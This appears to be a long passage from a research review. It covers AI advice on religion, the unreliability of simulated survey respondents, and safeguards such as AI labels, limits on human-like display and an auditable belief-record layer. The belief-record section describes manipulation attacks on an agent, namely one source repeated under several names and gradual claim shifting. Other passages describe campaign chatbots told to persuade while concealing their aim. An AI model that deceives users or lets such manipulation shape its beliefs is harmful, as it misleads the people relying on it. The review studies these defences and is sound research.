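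The researchers acknowledge that unequal treatment isn't always unfair. Some religions rarely accept converts, and Jehovah's Witnesses may shun members who leave. A friend would mention such things to someone thinking of joining. But shunning can't explain why models encouraged people to leave, because those who leave are the ones shunned. The models' answers seem to reflect a judgement of the organisation itself. That judgement may be well founded, but a user who asks for "thoughts" might not realise that he is getting one.

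The study used one short question with no earlier conversation, although a smaller check with other wordings put the religions in similar positions. GPT-5.4 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. Six human raters agreed closely with its scores on 28 answers, but the raters came from the research group.

### When religion goes unmentioned

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, test whether models leave religion out of their answers. They asked 27 models 150 questions that did not mention religion, on matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. Only about 8 per cent of answers named a religion, religious practice or religious leader, any of which was enough for full marks. In a survey, 1,125 Americans rated whether they would expect answers to such questions to refer to religion, and their average rating was "maybe".

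The study's design exaggerates the gap between what people expect and what models answer. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest gaps. They had already used a language model to filter the questions from real chats for ones that a good answer would connect with religion or spirituality. The survey asked about a conversation between "two ordinary people", but expecting a friend to mention God is different from wanting software to do so. The paper faults GPT-5.4 for answering "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and not discussing creation stories. It also gives no credit to an answer about past mistakes that recommends seeing a "spiritual advisor", although referrals to religious leaders are supposed to count.

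The paper contradicts itself on where religion is most absent. It concludes that models mention religion for abstract questions and neglect it in practical ones such as grief, but its results section reports higher scores for grief than for meaning and purpose. The paper still supports the more modest finding that models usually suggest neither a priest nor prayer on personal questions where many people would turn to one or the other.

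### Advice by the standards of a faith

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI advice agrees with the user's own religion. It contains 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy, each paired with an answer from that tradition's texts. Five models answered in three conditions: with no information about the user's faith, with one line saying which faith the user practised, and with a guide to giving advice within that faith. The user then pushed back, for instance by asking for practical advice without "the religious stuff". Two AI judges scored the conversations from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion within it would endorse).

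| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated in one line | With the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

When users did not state a faith, the average was +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but −0.03 for Roman Catholicism and Sunni Islam, which have more binding rules. Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found a common outlook they call "default therapeutic priors". The models treated personal choice as the highest good, guilt as a symptom to relieve and vows as open to renegotiation. When a Muslim user planned to miss Friday congregational prayer for a work meeting, Inkling correctly explained the obligation, then said that only he could decide whether missing it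 was acceptable.

Stating the faith roughly doubled the share of correct first answers. Under pressure, models still partly backed down from about one in six of those answers. Models given the guide backed down less, but the judges read the guide too, so those models had seen part of the marking scheme.

Scores on dilemmas that leave a person's faith unstated are easy to misread because the clues vary in strength. Some dilemmas contain strong clues, such as Friday prayer, and a model that misses them has failed. Where the clues are weak, a model that answers a Catholic as it would anyone else has not misread what it was told. People within a faith also disagree. The first Protestant test used one guide for six families of churches, and average scores ranged from +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas to +0.32 on Methodist ones. Kadous and colleagues replaced it with 36 questions on which seven Protestant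 traditions gave the same advice, so the new test leaves out everything they dispute.

Two AI models scored the answers, with no human raters. One of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also being tested, and the other, Claude Opus 4.8, came from the company that made the top-scoring model. The two largely agreed on the ranking. Experts checked samples for three of the traditions, and the expert on Sunni Islam was Kadous himself.

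All three studies have ties to CEFE-AI, a consortium of four religious universities that promotes accurate treatment of religion by AI. Its members wrote the first two with funding from the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which also employs a co-author of both, and the consortium partly funded FaithfulBench. The sponsors have an interest in finding that AI neglects or mistreats faith, so agreement among these studies is weaker support than agreement among independent teams would be. That interest could most affect the choice of questions and the standard for a good answer, which are also the most disputable parts of the designs.

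### Within the faith or neutral?

Kadous and colleagues rightly argue that the models' usual advice isn't neutral, because putting personal choice first is itself a moral position. If a believer asks whether a vow still binds her, her tradition has an answer, and "do what feels right" replaces that answer with another view. If she has said what she believes, a useful adviser will explain what her tradition requires and describe it as a duty.

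FaithfulBench deliberately measures advice against a tradition's texts, "not the user's approximation of it", and one of its cases shows where this goes too far. A practising Catholic must decide on behalf of a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained the Church's opposition and offered alternatives, which scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and say what was sensible. It gave great weight to the father's own choice, and its score fell to −1. That answer fails by the Church's standard, but the user had asked for another perspective, and it was the father's life. An assistant that followed this rule would hold people to doctrines they may doubt rather than respect their own beliefs.

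An assistant would do better to let the user choose the standpoint and to make clear which one an answer takes. It could explain that the Church forbids assisted dying, then answer the secular question in secular terms, without pretending that the two agree. Its account of the medical facts should be the same in both. Even when it is working within a faith, if a parent's religion forbids a blood transfusion that a child needs to survive, the assistant can acknowledge the belief but should still urge the parent to get the child treated.

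Guessing at a person's faith is riskier than responding to one they have stated. In a companion project to FaithfulBench, researchers trained a model to give religious advice without being told the user's religion. The share of its answers on Wingate and colleagues' benchmark with meaningful religious content rose from 1 to 30 per cent. Some users would welcome that, but others would get religious guidance they didn't want. If a father says his family keeps the Sabbath, the assistant can help him plan for a phone that stays off from Friday evening to Saturday night. If it has only his surname, it should leave religion out or ask him.

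## Simulated respondents and the misreporting of public opinion

The assistant also told the father that most parents now agree with waiting. Suppose the phone company wants figures to support that claim. It could pay a polling firm to question a thousand parents, or it could have a language model answer as a thousand different parents, which takes minutes and costs very little. A *synthetic respondent* is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would, and a set of them is a *silicon sample*. Market researchers, campaigns and academics already use synthetic respondents. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists synthetic surveys among the problems facing American pollsters.

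### How a synthetic survey is made

The company first needs a list of people to imitate. The simplest descriptions, called personas, contain only a few facts. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) described simulated Americans by sex, age, region and education. The survey firm Verasight built a more elaborate list for *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* It drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million voter types, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and survey figures on party identification. A *digital twin* imitates one real person, using a description that also includes things that person has told researchers, such as answers to earlier surveys.

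Each description then goes into a prompt with a survey question. Small choices at this step can change the result. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that giving models the same facts in a different order, with no change in wording, could move estimates of overall opinion by ten points or more.

The model can answer by picking an option or by giving a probability for each one, and *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tries both. Doudkin shows how much this choice can affect the results. In three surveys that let people tick several options, 66 of the 128 options, counted across all the models, were never ticked by any simulated respondent. About 22 per cent of real Americans reported a visit to an emergency room, but two of five models produced nobody who had been to one. If women of fifty each have a 22 per cent chance of having gone, "no" is the most likely answer for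 every one of them, so a model that always picks the most likely answer reports zero visits. When Doudkin asked for probabilities instead, every option had an estimate above zero, and on the two surveys that let people tick as many options as they liked, the average error fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

The company may then have to weight the answers. If 30 per cent of its simulated parents are graduates but 40 per cent of real parents are, each graduate's answer should count 40/30, or 1.33 times, and everyone else's 60/70, or 0.86 times. Weighting corrects the mix of people in the sample but not errors in the answers the model generates for them.

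Finally, someone has to compare the simulated answers with those of real people. Matching the overall result is weak evidence that the simulation works. Doudkin also asked the same models directly, without personas, what share of the population would tick each option. These direct estimates missed the real figures by 6.3 points on average, while the panels of simulated people who ticked options missed by 12.4. Panels that gave probabilities did about as well as the direct question. A company that only wants a total may therefore gain nothing from simulating a thousand parents. Getting the same result twice is also weak evidence. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study of meat alternatives, repeated over three weeks, in which silicon samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not equally good at reproducing people's.

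### Early hopes and warnings

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies and had it predict their votes. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that the predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94, on a measure designed for yes-or-no data. In an evenly divided electorate, that would mean predicting roughly 86 to 89 per cent of votes correctly. The study started the interest in simulated respondents, or "silicon samples". But the task was fairly easy, because the descriptions included party and ideology, and guessing from party alone would also have worked well.

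Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their feelings about social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the simulated answers varied much less. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned about *flattening*, which they described as portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. The word now also covers making different groups look alike.

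### A correct average can hide two opposite errors

Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. In group A, 40 per cent agree that children should wait for a phone, and in group B, 60 per cent do. The table compares these figures with those from two invented models.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | Gap between groups | Variation in answers explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
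| Real people | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points | 4% |
| Flattening model | 48% | 52% | 50% | 4 points | 0.2% |
| Exaggerating model | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80 points | 64% |

Both models get the overall figure exactly right. A company relying on the first would see no reason to treat the groups differently, while one relying on the second would disregard most of a group in which two people in five agree. The exaggerating model also flattens opinion in the older sense, because it has 90 per cent of group A giving the same answer when the group actually splits 60 to 40.

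A model can exaggerate the difference between groups because it tries to predict each person's answer as accurately as possible. If 60 per cent of group A disagree with a statement and 60 per cent of group B agree, the model does best by answering "disagree" for everyone in A and "agree" for everyone in B. It is then right 60 per cent of the time, but the simulated groups show 0 and 100 per cent agreement instead of 40 and 60. A model that answered at random in the true proportions would describe both groups correctly but be right about individuals only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model can therefore score well on individuals and still give a very inaccurate picture of the groups.

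### Evidence of exaggeration

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins of people on its own survey panel. A model received each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then filled in new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concludes that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The exaggerating model in the table has the same faults, and giving the twins people's earlier answers did not remove them. Pew has a stake in human surveys, since it believes that measuring opinion requires speaking to the public,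 but other researchers have found the same pattern.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from an American survey of social attitudes and sixteen from a survey of values in 63 countries. When the question was about Americans' confidence in banks, politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real people's answers but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. In the two-group example, that is equivalent to widening a gap of 12 points to 82.

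Chen and colleagues also worked out how this would affect a company choosing which group to target. The models inflated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. A company relying on them would have targeted the wrong group in half of the American cases and in most of the international ones. In up to 41 per cent of cases on the international questions, the models showed a split between groups that did not exist among real people.

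The models predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple table listing the most common real answer for each type of person. They at best matched the table on the American questions, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the international ones. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

### Evidence of flattening

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, November 2026) found the opposite error. It examined whether survey organisations need to disclose panelists' personal records to a model. The researchers took two completed American surveys, one about economic inequality and one about national identity, and gave eleven open models eight of each person's answers, with or without 15 demographic facts. The models then gave probabilities for that person's answers to other questions. The researchers focused on real differences between groups that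 were at least five points wide and unlikely to be due to chance.

Even with the demographic facts, the median language model produced differences about a fifth of their real size (see the flattening row of the table). It missed 55 per cent of the real differences in the inequality survey. Across both surveys, about one in nine of the differences the models found pointed the wrong way. An ordinary statistical model, fitted to other people's answers to the same questions, produced differences that were 74 per cent of their real size in one survey and 55 per cent in the other. Larger language models did better, but the best found only about 60 per cent of the differences in the inequality survey, compared with 82 per cent for the statistical model.

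The median model reproduced 76 per cent of differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 per cent of differences in attitudes. Roman Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, whereas seven of the eleven models showed atheists as more likely to say this.

To see where the differences in the models' answers came from, Wang and colleagues gave the models each person's answers with somebody else's demographic profile. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own investments outside a retirement account than people on $30,000 to $50,000. In the simulated answers, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by people's actual incomes. The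 models had mostly relied on the profile in the prompt rather than on what the person had said. A company would not notice this if it only checked whether a silicon sample reproduced well-known differences between rich and poor.

### Why the studies disagree

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) traces the favourable and unfavourable results to one tendency. Models' answers match what one would expect from a given profile much more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. If the profile contains a strong cue, such as income on a question about investments, the model applies it to nearly everyone who shares the label, and the gap between groups grows. If the model finds no cue, or has learned the wrong one, different groups get similar or reversed answers. In that case, the model may fall back on its default opinions.

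Which groups are compared probably matters too. Wang and colleagues looked only at groups that really differ, so a model that is unsure which groups differ will mostly appear to shrink the gaps. Chen and colleagues included groups that barely differ, where almost any error looks like exaggeration. The answer format may also contribute, since picking one option pushes groups apart while averaging probabilities tends to bring them together. But Chen and colleagues tried both formats, so format can't be the whole explanation.

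In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the model's estimates for every party group were closer to an even split than the group's real answers. Its estimates were off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. This is surprising because politics should be a strong cue in an American opinion poll.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to politics and technology. The models understated the differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Overall, their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

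Ratto's finding is worse than it may sound, because mild flattening can't explain it. In the two-group example, giving both groups the average of 50 per cent misses each by 10 points. The flattening model misses each by only 8, so it beats the average, while the exaggerating model misses by 30. A model that has the overall figure right can do worse than the average only by reversing the gap or more than doubling it. The models must therefore often have reversed differences, greatly exaggerated them or misjudged the overall level of opinion.

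Standard measures of error can miss flattening. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) proposes measuring the percentage of the real difference between countries that survives in a simulation. As a check, the researchers deliberately flattened real survey data until only 62 per cent of that difference survived. For the flattened data, a common measure of the distance between simulated and real answers was less than half a per cent of its usual value for a language model, so a buyer who saw only that measure would think the data almost perfect.

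### Answers that match and people who don't exist

Even if a model got every group's percentages right on every question, its simulated respondents might still not resemble real people. Suppose half of parents want to wait for a phone, half want phones banned at school, and these are the same parents. If a simulation got both figures right but generated the answers independently, half of its parents would have combinations of views that no real parent holds, such as wanting to wait but opposing the ban, and the company would design its campaign for them.

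Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measure this problem in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and find how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one. They then take the distance that 95 per cent of real people fall within and divide it by the equivalent distance between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to real ones as another human sample would be, and higher scores mean the simulation leaves some real people without a close match.

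Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey, where lower scores are better. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real totals scored 1.16 and 1.25, and a statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. The comparison favors these statistical methods, because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. But it shows how poorly the simulations reproduced the way a real person's answers fit together. Llama 3.3's responses clustered around typical sets of answers, while on the election survey Qwen 3.5 also produced sets unlike those of any real respondent.

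More powerful models and more reasoning helped in some cases. Adjusting the models' answers to match the real totals also helped, lowering their scores, but no setting did as well as the statistical model with correlations.

### A test on elections that had not happened

Most of these tests use published surveys, which a model may have read in training. Verasight avoided this by using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate votes for 14 Senate races in 2026 and finalizing the forecasts five weeks before election day.

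| | Simulated voters | Average of real polls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulated voters' answers generally differed between groups in the right direction, but by too little. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

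Verasight sells surveys of people, so it gains from this result. Fixing the forecasts in advance limits how much that interest could have influenced the comparison. But the firm also designed the simulation, and a company that sells synthetic surveys might have built a better one. The gap between the two methods is small for a sample of only 14 races. Much of the error in both methods was a shared lean towards Republicans. Without it, the typical errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points.

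The simulation also depended on real votes and survey answers, because Verasight had matched its personas to past election results and Pew's figures. Elections are close to a best case for the method, because so much has already been written about how different kinds of people vote.

### The best case for simulated respondents

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, explains that a poll can measure what people think now or forecast what they will do. A pollster can forecast an election without talking to voters, and if a model predicts the count well, its method hardly matters. But a claim that most parents favour waiting is a measurement, and the evidence for it is the parents' own answers.

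Some forecasts have gone well. In early work, Horton found that language models reproduced the general pattern of several economic experiments, including one on how a minimum wage affects hiring. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) notes that models tend to overestimate the size of experimental effects. A company could still use such a model to choose which of ten messages to test on real parents, as long as it ranked them in roughly the right order. González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, generated almost 190,000 synthetic profiles for a Chilean survey, and the answers were over 90 per cent accurate on questions about trust. But accuracy varied widely between questions, so success on one does not reliably predict success on another.

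Pretesting is a safer use. A researcher can test a draft questionnaire on simulated parents to find confusing questions or missing answer options. If the simulation flags a problem that isn't there or misses a real one, it does little harm, because real people answer the final version.

Real answers can also correct a simulation. Suppose the company surveys 400 parents and finds that 50 per cent favour waiting, but the model had predicted 62 per cent for the same parents, which is 12 points too high. If the model predicts 60 per cent for 100,000 other parents drawn from the same population, the corrected estimate is 48 per cent. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. The margin of error from the 400 real answers alone is about 5 points. It would fall to about 4.2 points if the model explained a quarter of the variation in parents' answers, as if the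 company had interviewed another 133 people, and would not fall at all if the model explained none. The model might predict no better than a table of age, sex and education, judging by the evidence from Chen and colleagues.

Simulations work best on questions that pollsters have already asked many times, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace surveys altogether. Verasight's digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but they were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because all of them shared the model's mistakes. Nobody can tell how wrong a simulation is on a new question without asking people. On familiar questions, a conventional statistical model may do better than a simulation, as it did in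 the study by Wang and colleagues.

### How a false picture of opinion does harm

Simulated voters are useful to political campaigns because they are cheap. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team drew up rules for simulated focus groups. The team advises parties against using these groups to learn how voters understand politics. It says a party using them to make decisions should consider how much is at stake and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Brainstorming about a slogan would be acceptable, but deciding whether to join an alliance would not. Novelli worries that models imitate average people well but do badly with outliers, who often change other people's minds.

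Futurism describes a Verasight test in which a model greatly exaggerated Black voters' disapproval of Trump. A Republican campaign that believed the figure might decide these voters weren't worth visiting, and a Democratic one might take their support for granted. Both would hear less from real Black voters, so neither would be likely to discover the mistake. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarises earlier tests in which figures for the whole population were within four points on common political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

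Governments might want to use simulated respondents in place of people whom surveys struggle to reach. Kennedy and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models also erased differences between groups in access to services. A health department that simulated its poorest patients might wrongly conclude that they could see a doctor as easily as everyone else, and cut the clinic they depended on.

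People whose views are misreported have grounds for complaint even if no policy changes. In the survey of national identity, people of Mexican origin were more likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. Six of Wang and colleagues' eleven models showed the opposite. A report based on those models would misrepresent what Mexican Americans value, and they would have no recorded answers of their own to dispute it with. Digital twins also put privacy at risk. In the inequality survey data, four demographic facts and eight earlier answers were enough to single out 90 per cent of respondents.

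False findings can also spread beyond the organisation that bought them. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that politicians may ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public as fact. If people are influenced by what others seem to believe, some real opinions could move towards the simulated ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes how simulated answers published as ordinary survey data could enter both the next model's training text and the human data that researchers use to judge that model. Clear labels would help, and *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, proposes a framework for disclosing the use of AI. Without a label, an assistant could cite the phone company's simulated survey as real when another father asks what most parents think.

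## Safeguards in design and testing

If the phone company labelled its survey as simulated, the next father could give it less weight. Labels are also a popular safeguard against persuasive chatbots, because they cost little and are easy to inspect. How much a label helps depends on the information it contains.

### Labels and disclosures

An AI label prevents deception about who or what is speaking. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether it also weakens persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that aim. One group got no notice. A second saw an AI label on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue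 for and the order to conceal its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label added little information, since at least 98 per cent of every group recognised the chatbot as an AI. But that can't fully explain why the label didn't reduce persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, only 31 per cent of people who read unlabelled policy messages thought an AI had written them. About 95 per cent of those who saw an AI label believed it, yet the label made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded people.

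Labelling an AI as an AI may even lower people's resistance to its arguments. Tormala and Lu's readers were more open to an argument when they thought an AI had written it, although Ballot and colleagues found that a supposed human changed more minds about health conspiracies. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people who believed their debate opponent was an AI had 37 per cent higher odds of moving towards its view. This is only a correlation, and some people may have decided their opponent was an AI because it was so convincing.

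Disclosing the chatbot's purpose worked better, but it gives sponsors a reason to describe their aims vaguely. People who read the instructions argued back more, but they also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to the notices. The father would benefit from a notice that a maker of basic phones had told the assistant to argue against smartphones. Such a notice can't reveal a slant that comes from training, because nobody gave the assistant an instruction to disclose.

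Recognising how an AI exerts influence is not enough to resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants noticed that an AI was using their personal information in its arguments and felt more influenced, but they still moved towards its view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes a model's manipulative tactics, but users who see those tactics may still be influenced by them.

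Warnings about bias can also make people less receptive to accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on some question. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. It was less persuasive when they warned participants that its training data leaned towards the opposing party.

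Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could deepen the distress of isolated people, according to an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. WUWM (2026) reports that they also think reminders might encourage users to disclose intimate matters without the confidentiality a doctor or lawyer would owe them. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but they are a reason to test the timing and wording of reminders.

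### Limits on human-like display

A chatbot can sound like a friend even when a banner tells users that it is an AI. *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reports that ChatGPT once said it could not form friendships, but two years later, when the essay's author asked one of ChatGPT's voices whether they were friends, it answered, "Of course we are!" The essay proposes that developers include only the human-like features a system needs to do its job, and justify any others.

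Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *All Too Human?* that developers deliberately add some of these features, such as names, voices and typing icons. Those are easy to remove. Others come from training on text in which people describe their own lives, so removing them takes further training.

Claims of lived experience are the simplest case. If the assistant tells the father, "When my own daughter was twelve, I made her wait," the statement is false on any theory of mind. Claims about feelings are harder to judge. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, makes the best-known argument for banning them in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025). He predicts systems that combine fluent language, long memory, apparent goals and claims of experience so convincingly that many people will think they are conscious. He fears that this will feed delusions and dependence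 and divide society over AI rights. He wants AI to present itself only as AI, claim no emotions such as guilt or jealousy, and include deliberate moments that break the illusion.

In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Suleyman adds that a system trained to think it may be conscious would be harder to control. He criticises Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document used in training, because it describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. He calls this circular because Anthropic trains the model to express uncertainty about itself and people then treat what it says as a sign of an inner life.

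Suleyman is right that a model's trained statements are weak evidence, but so are its trained denials. If a developer trains a model to say "I have no feelings", the sentence doesn't show whether it has any. Suleyman has other reasons for thinking it has none, mainly that consciousness probably requires a living body, and he accepts that the science is unsettled. A flat denial therefore expresses more certainty than the evidence supports. An assistant can still say plainly that it is an AI system, which company runs it, and that it has never raised a child.

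Forced denials may also damage a model's other reports about itself. DeTure (2026) argues this in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, after testing 115 models. The models chose something to write for their own enjoyment, wrote it, and then described what that was like. They denied having preferences in 11 per cent of conversations and denied having experiences in 18 per cent of the later descriptions. For GPT-5.1, these rates were 5 per cent for preferences and 85 per cent for experiences.

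Reversals like this show that denials depend on the question, but not that they are false, because a model can choose a subject without enjoying it. The last set of questions also cited research on AI introspection, which may have encouraged models to report experiences. Claims to consciousness have a source in training too, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that pretraining text is full of references to consciousness. DeTure's wider claim, that training a model to deny experience makes it less honest elsewhere, is still a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues did find, however, that small models' claims about consciousness were linked to their views on distant subjects such as God.

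There is little evidence that limiting human-like display protects people from persuasion. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT more conscious were no more willing to take its advice, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not change the judgements they measured. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethical studies and found little evidence linking particular effects to particular design rules. The limits are better suited to preventing emotional attachment and misplaced trust. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that human-like cues increase both engagement and trust, including unwarranted trust. The main drawback of the limits for a company is losing that engagement.

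### Auditable belief updates

None of these measures shows why a system reached a conclusion. In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed an explicit record of a system's "beliefs", by which they mean only stored commitments that guide later actions, in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. Each entry lists a claim's strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the sources and a score for how vulnerable it is to manipulation. The record is meant to stop false claims from building up in a system's memory or spreading between AI agents.

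Suppose the assistant's record gives the claim "most parents favour waiting" a strength of 0.50. The assistant then finds three articles saying that 80 per cent of parents want to wait and urging readers to act before it is too late. The update goes through three stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model extracts the claim, links it to passages in the articles and suggests raising its strength by 0.30.
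2. **Verify.** The software traces the articles to their origin. All three repeat one press release from the phone company, so they count as a single source. The software then scores the quality of the evidence and the pressure in the wording.
3. **Commit.** The software calculates the largest change that the evidence allows, cuts the proposed change down to that size if necessary, and records the decision with its reasons.

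The limit on the change is

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim and r is the pressure in the message, each from 0 to 1. The setting η controls how large any update can be. The table compares the articles with a proper survey, using invented scores and η set to 1.

| | Three articles, one press release | Survey of 2,000 parents |
|---|---|---|
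| Proposed change | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Evidence quality (Q) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty (u) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pressure (r) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Largest change allowed (B) | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| New strength | 0.59 | 0.80 |

If the evidence quality had fallen below a set minimum, the software would have stored nothing. If it had been unable to trace the articles, it would have held the update for checking. It also compares the total change with the total evidence, so a fourth article based on the same press release can't raise the figure further. This corrects the father's mistake of counting one system's repeated claim as fresh evidence.

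The formula permits smaller changes when uncertainty is greater. This is odd, because a person who updates by weighing precision should move further in response to good evidence when they are unsure. With u at 0.9, even the survey could raise the claim's strength by only 0.09, the same as the press release in the table. Raising η would help the system learn, but it would also loosen the limit on weak evidence.

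Li and colleagues tested the checks on a GPT-4o mini agent over four rounds of attempted manipulation. Some attacks repeated one source under several names, and others gradually shifted a claim.

| Defence | Harmful updates stored (of 240) | Sound updates blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that judges sources | 20 | 10 |
| Proposed system without checks for shared sources and gradual build-up | 74 | 0 |
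| Full proposed system | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score should be treated with some caution, because the attacks were of the kinds that the two extra checks are meant to catch, and the agent used a small, older model. In a test with images and text, Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe answers to 68 per cent of 1,013 deceptive requests. Adding the record and its checks reduced this to 8 per cent while blocking 2.5 per cent of harmless cases. A stricter setting reduced unsafe answers to 1.8 per cent but blocked nearly 19 per cent of the harmless cases held back for testing.

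Li and colleagues raise several objections themselves. The extra layer adds complexity, perhaps for no clear gain in short or harmless conversations. It can be brittle, because errors in turning language into entries carry over into later decisions. Such filters may also misread dialects and block some groups more than others.

Their ethical objections are more serious. If the record covers a user's beliefs as well as the system's, it threatens mental privacy by showing which convictions are weak. A platform could also take control of the system and choose which evidence gets through. The design makes this easier because one component predicts how different messages would change another party's beliefs and selects the one that brings them closest to the agent's goal, which would be useful to the phone company. Li and colleagues suggest restricting access, deleting scores quickly and letting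 users contest them, but these protections depend on whoever runs the system.

The record is also limited to what the software stores. A bias in the model's weights can still affect which claims the model extracts and how it words an answer, so an auditor would have to check whether changing an entry changes what the assistant does.

### Uncertainty and training against sycophancy

A confident tone can give a claim more weight than it deserves. Calibration addresses this by matching stated confidence to accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the claims an assistant rates as 70 per cent likely are true. Consistent probabilities, such as those the best models gave Smolin and Wilder, can still be inaccurate, so developers have to check calibration separately. The drawback is that hedging weakens true statements too, as it did in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

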